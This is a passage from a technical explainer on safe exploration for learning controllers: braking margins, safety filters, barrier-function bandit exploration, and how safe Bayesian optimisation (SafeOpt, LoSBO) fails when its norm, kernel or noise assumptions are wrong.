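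Braking at a wall is a more favourable case. In Saligrama's version, every episode starts at the same distance D from the wall, and the controller chooses the initial speed, brakes fully and takes a noisy measurement of the deceleration. If the braking strength is b, the highest safe speed is √(2Db). Each safe stop adds a measurement and each reset restores the full distance, so the controller can keep gathering evidence without limit.

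The controller still has to leave a margin. The plain average of its measurements is too high half the time, so a controller that relies on it has a 50% chance of hitting the wall in the next episode. More data shorten the overrun but do not make it less likely. By the eleventh episode, the chance of at least one overrun is 82%.

With measurement noise of 0.3 m/s² and 100 earlier episodes, subtracting a margin of only 0.05 m/s² from the average reduces the risk in the next episode to 5%. If the true strength is 1 m/s², this lowers the speed by about 2.5%. A guarantee for all episodes together requires a larger margin. Saligrama's controller used such a margin and had no overruns in 20,000 simulated runs of 5,000 episodes, while its speed approached the best possible. The theorem behind it covers a single unknown constant and requires a reset after every episode.

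### Learning from a few failures

These limits apply to a controller that must be safe with high probability whichever plausible model is true. Saligrama notes that the argument no longer holds if the rule instead sets a budget for total violation. Earlier work showed that such a budget can allow nearly optimal learning in a simpler type of learning problem. In the machine example, if overheating only trips a fuse, three rounds at full power show whether the machine is worn.

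Whether a few failures are acceptable depends on how much damage they do. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a robot whose crash only ends a trial with a medical treatment that harms a patient. For the robot, accepting some crashes may allow bolder exploration and lead to a better final controller.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, ask how much a learner has to know about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. They consider a filter that replaces a proposed action, if it is forbidden, with the nearest allowed one. In each viable state, the filter has to allow the safe action nearest to the proposed one and forbid every unsafe action at least as close. It can be wrong about all other actions.

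For example, suppose a controller proposes coasting, but only braking at 1.5 m/s² or more keeps the cart in a viable state. The filter must allow braking at 1.5 m/s² and forbid coasting, weaker braking, and acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s². It doesn't matter if the filter mistakenly allows acceleration at 2 m/s². Braking at 1.5 m/s² is closer to coasting, so the filter selects that instead.

Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action variable. The learner started with a fixed controller and a cautious estimate of which actions were safe. It then ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps, each starting from a random state that was safe according to its current estimate. The craft failed in four episodes, the last of which was the fifteenth.

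After 196 measurements, the filtered controller was safe from nearly every viable state, and its actions differed from the best ones by an average of only 2% of the action range. The learner had still missed many safe actions. Its estimate of the safe set was 43% too small because it had explored only the parts this controller needed.

That saving depends on the controller staying the same. When Massiani and colleagues used a controller that proposed random actions, the learner had to find almost the whole set, and after 197 measurements its estimate was 9% too small. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes its proposals throughout training, so it may reach unsafe actions that the filter has never had to forbid. The four failures also occurred in a system with two variables in total, but a walking robot has a much larger boundary to explore and would probably fail more often.

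### Exploring without a backup controller

In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) aim to avoid every failure without a backup controller. Their method combines a control barrier function h with a Gaussian process, which gives a range for how fast h would change under each action. If at least one action meets the barrier condition even at the low end of its range, the method chooses the one closest to the proposed action. If none does, it tries the action whose range has the highest upper end, measures the result, updates the model and checks again.

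Algorithms for *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, often use the same optimistic rule. Either the action works as well as hoped, or the measurement narrows the range of its possible outcomes. This method starts exploring only when it runs out of certified actions, whereas the car in Castañeda and colleagues' work tests its brakes while it is still far from danger.

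The theorem guarantees safety for all time with probability at least 1 − δ under these conditions:

- The function h is a valid barrier function for the real system, and every state has an action that meets the barrier condition with a margin ε to spare.
- Engineers know a limit B on the norm of the dynamics, and limits on how fast the state and h can change.
- The measurement noise has no extreme outliers.
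- The system starts well inside the safe set, where α(h) is at least ε.
- The time Δt between measurements is short enough.

The last condition arises because the method needs up to N measurements before it can certify an action everywhere in the safe set. The system must not be able to use up its safety reserve during that time:

Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h L_x N)

L_α, L_h and L_x limit how quickly α, h and the state can change. (The inequality in the paper's theorem is reversed, but the proof requires a short interval.) With a reserve of 0.25 metres, a margin that can shrink by 8 metres per second and N = 100, measurements must be at most 0.3 milliseconds apart. N grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε reduces the permitted interval to an eighth or less.

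The method therefore requires a valid barrier function instead of a backup controller. The barrier function guarantees that a safe action exists in each state, while a backup controller also identifies one. When the system's dynamics are largely unknown, finding a valid barrier function may be as hard as finding a backup controller.

Capone and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a car followed another car, and the learner had no model of how the following car responds. The learner used ten initial measurements only to choose the kernel's settings. With a new measurement every 10 microseconds, the following car kept the required distance, and after about six seconds it no longer needed exploratory actions. A simulated quadrotor stopped needing them after about two seconds, but the simulation allowed thrust of up to about 1,500 times gravity.

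They then ran 100 simulations from different starting states at each of several measurement rates. The method failed in some runs at the lower rates, though less often than a version that explored with random actions. The first tests also used 100,000 measurements per second, far more than the 60 per second that Vignola and colleagues used in their tests on a real car.

### When the assumed bounds are wrong

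The bound B on the norm appears in many theorems about Gaussian processes because it determines how wide the intervals have to be. A speed limit or a maximum braking force has a clear physical meaning, but the norm depends on the kernel as well as on the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues write that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a bound on it from what they know about a machine. Some numerical methods calculate lower bounds on the norm, but safety requires an upper bound.

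*Bayesian optimisation* tunes a few settings in as few trials as possible, using a statistical model of how well each setting works. When it tunes a controller, each trial is an episode with one choice of settings. SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm from 2015, starts with settings known to be safe. It tries others only if the model's lower limit on their scores, μ − βσ, and a smoothness bound show that the scores will stay above a safety threshold. Researchers have applied such algorithms to drones and deep brain stimulation.

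The theory gives a formula for β, but Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a heuristic instead, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. The versions that calculated β aimed for a failure probability of at most 1%:

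| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

Final performance measures how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold towards the best possible score. LoSBO, in the last row, is the paper's own fix. In the second row, the average of 0.86% is below the 1% target, but for the worst function more than 13% of runs were unsafe. The guarantee should hold for each function separately, because an engineer tuning a particular machine faces only one.

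Choosing a very large B to be safe can also keep the algorithm from exploring. It never started exploring in 30% of runs even with the correct value, and in 68% with twice that value. Engineers don't know what would count as very large, since they can't easily connect the norm to anything they measure.

A wrong kernel can also cause failures, especially if its length scale is too long. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver exactly 2 m/s² in tests at 1, 2 and 3 m/s but only 1.7 m/s² at 4 m/s. With the earlier prior, a length scale of 1 m/s and β = 2, the lower limit at 4 m/s is 1.63 m/s², so the interval includes the true value. With a length scale of 4 m/s, the lower limit is 1.86 m/s², and the interval excludes the true value because the tests at lower speeds count as strong evidence about a speed that the cart has never tried. More tests at the same three speeds would narrow the interval further.

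Fiedler and colleagues also tested a length scale four times too long, with β calculated from the correct norm. The paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, which is inconsistent because an average can't exceed the worst case. The algorithm performed worse with a length scale five times too short. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference.

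Another test used 100 measurements between 0 and 1 and checked the intervals from −2 to 2. With β = 2 and the correct kernel, the true function left its interval somewhere in 27% of cases on average, though the figure varied greatly between functions. This is a simplified problem with one input, and a learned model of a robot has to extrapolate in many more directions.

### Repairs and what they cost

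The most direct fix is to calculate β from the theory. On one function, SafeOpt with β = 2 had unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, while the version with the calculated β and the correct norm had none. Calculating β this way requires a valid B, and it is why many runs in the table never started.

*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data instead. It does so locally, so the algorithm can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth. The method still assumes the function fits the kernel, and an estimate that is too low can lead to unsafe trials.

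*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) derives modified error bounds for when kernel settings such as the length scale are unknown. These bounds rest on a different assumption, that the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose settings come from a known probability distribution. Engineers must then justify that distribution instead of a single length scale.

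LoSBO, the repair by Fiedler and colleagues, does not use the Gaussian process for safety at all. If a setting x has produced the measured score y, another setting x′ counts as safe if:

y − E − L |x′ − x| ≥ safety threshold

E is the largest possible measurement error, and L limits how fast the score can change between settings. Suppose the score is the distance left when the cart stops, which must be at least zero. At one setting, the measured distance is 1 metre, with an error of at most 0.1 metres, and changing the setting by 1 unit changes the distance by at most 2 metres. Every setting within 0.45 units of that one is then certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. The Gaussian process only chooses which of the safe settings to try next, so a bad model can slow the search but can't cause a crash.

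If the correct value of L was 4, a change of 0.45 units could reduce the distance by 1.8 metres and send the cart into the wall. Estimating L during tuning doesn't solve the problem, because the trials needed for the estimate already have to be safe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody could do for a real machine. They haven't proved that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and they suspect it doesn't in some unusual cases.

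A test on a real vehicle suggests that engineers can sometimes find a suitable L. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several safety constraints and uses it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. Each trial was a lap of a test track, and the car had to stay on the track and satisfy the other constraints on every lap. The paper suggests estimating the smoothness bounds by sensitivity analysis or from simulation data.

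The tuning improved on the initial controller both in simulation and on the vehicle, without the car leaving the track or violating another constraint. In an earlier study by other researchers, safe Bayesian optimisation of a single parameter on a race car led to some violations. The newer result is encouraging, but a test on one vehicle can't show that the bounds hold for every setting. A simulation that is smoother than the real car would also give an L that is too low.

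### Wrong noise and changing machines

The usual theorems behind these intervals also assume that measurement errors average out to zero and are rarely very large. A sensor that always reads 0.1 m/s² too high breaks the first assumption. After 100 tests at one speed, the cart's interval from the joint guarantee had shrunk to ±0.03 m/s², so this constant error would put the true braking strength outside it. More measurements would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

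LoSBO can handle a constant error as long as E, the assumed limit on the error, is large enough to include it, but a single error larger than E can make an unsafe setting look safe. Even when E exactly equals the largest possible error, a safe setting near the threshold may produce a reading below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice the largest error, which reduces these false alarms but makes the search more cautious.

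Most of the guarantees also assume that the machine stays the same. Saligrama's braking result, for example, requires constant braking strength. Methods that permanently rule out models after each update, like that of Prajapat and colleagues, are especially vulnerable, because a model they have ruled out may become correct as the brakes wear.

A sudden change, such as the fan in Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor test, can cause failures immediately. Their check on the measured accelerations can detect a change only after it has affected the machine's motion, so the machine needs enough room to recover.

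Gradual wear is harder to notice. Suppose the cart's brakes initially deliver 2 m/s² at every speed and lose 0.002 m/s² per episode. After 100 episodes they deliver 1.8 m/s², but the average of all the measurements is 1.9. Using the lower end of a ±0.03 interval around that average, the learner allows 4.28 metres to stop from 4 m/s, but the cart needs 4.44.

If the learner uses only the last ten measurements, the average is 1.81 and the interval widens to about ±0.09. The interval then contains the true strength, and the learner allows about 4.6 metres for stopping from 4 m/s. It can no longer use starts at that speed between 4.44 and 4.6 metres from the wall, although the cart could stop from them.
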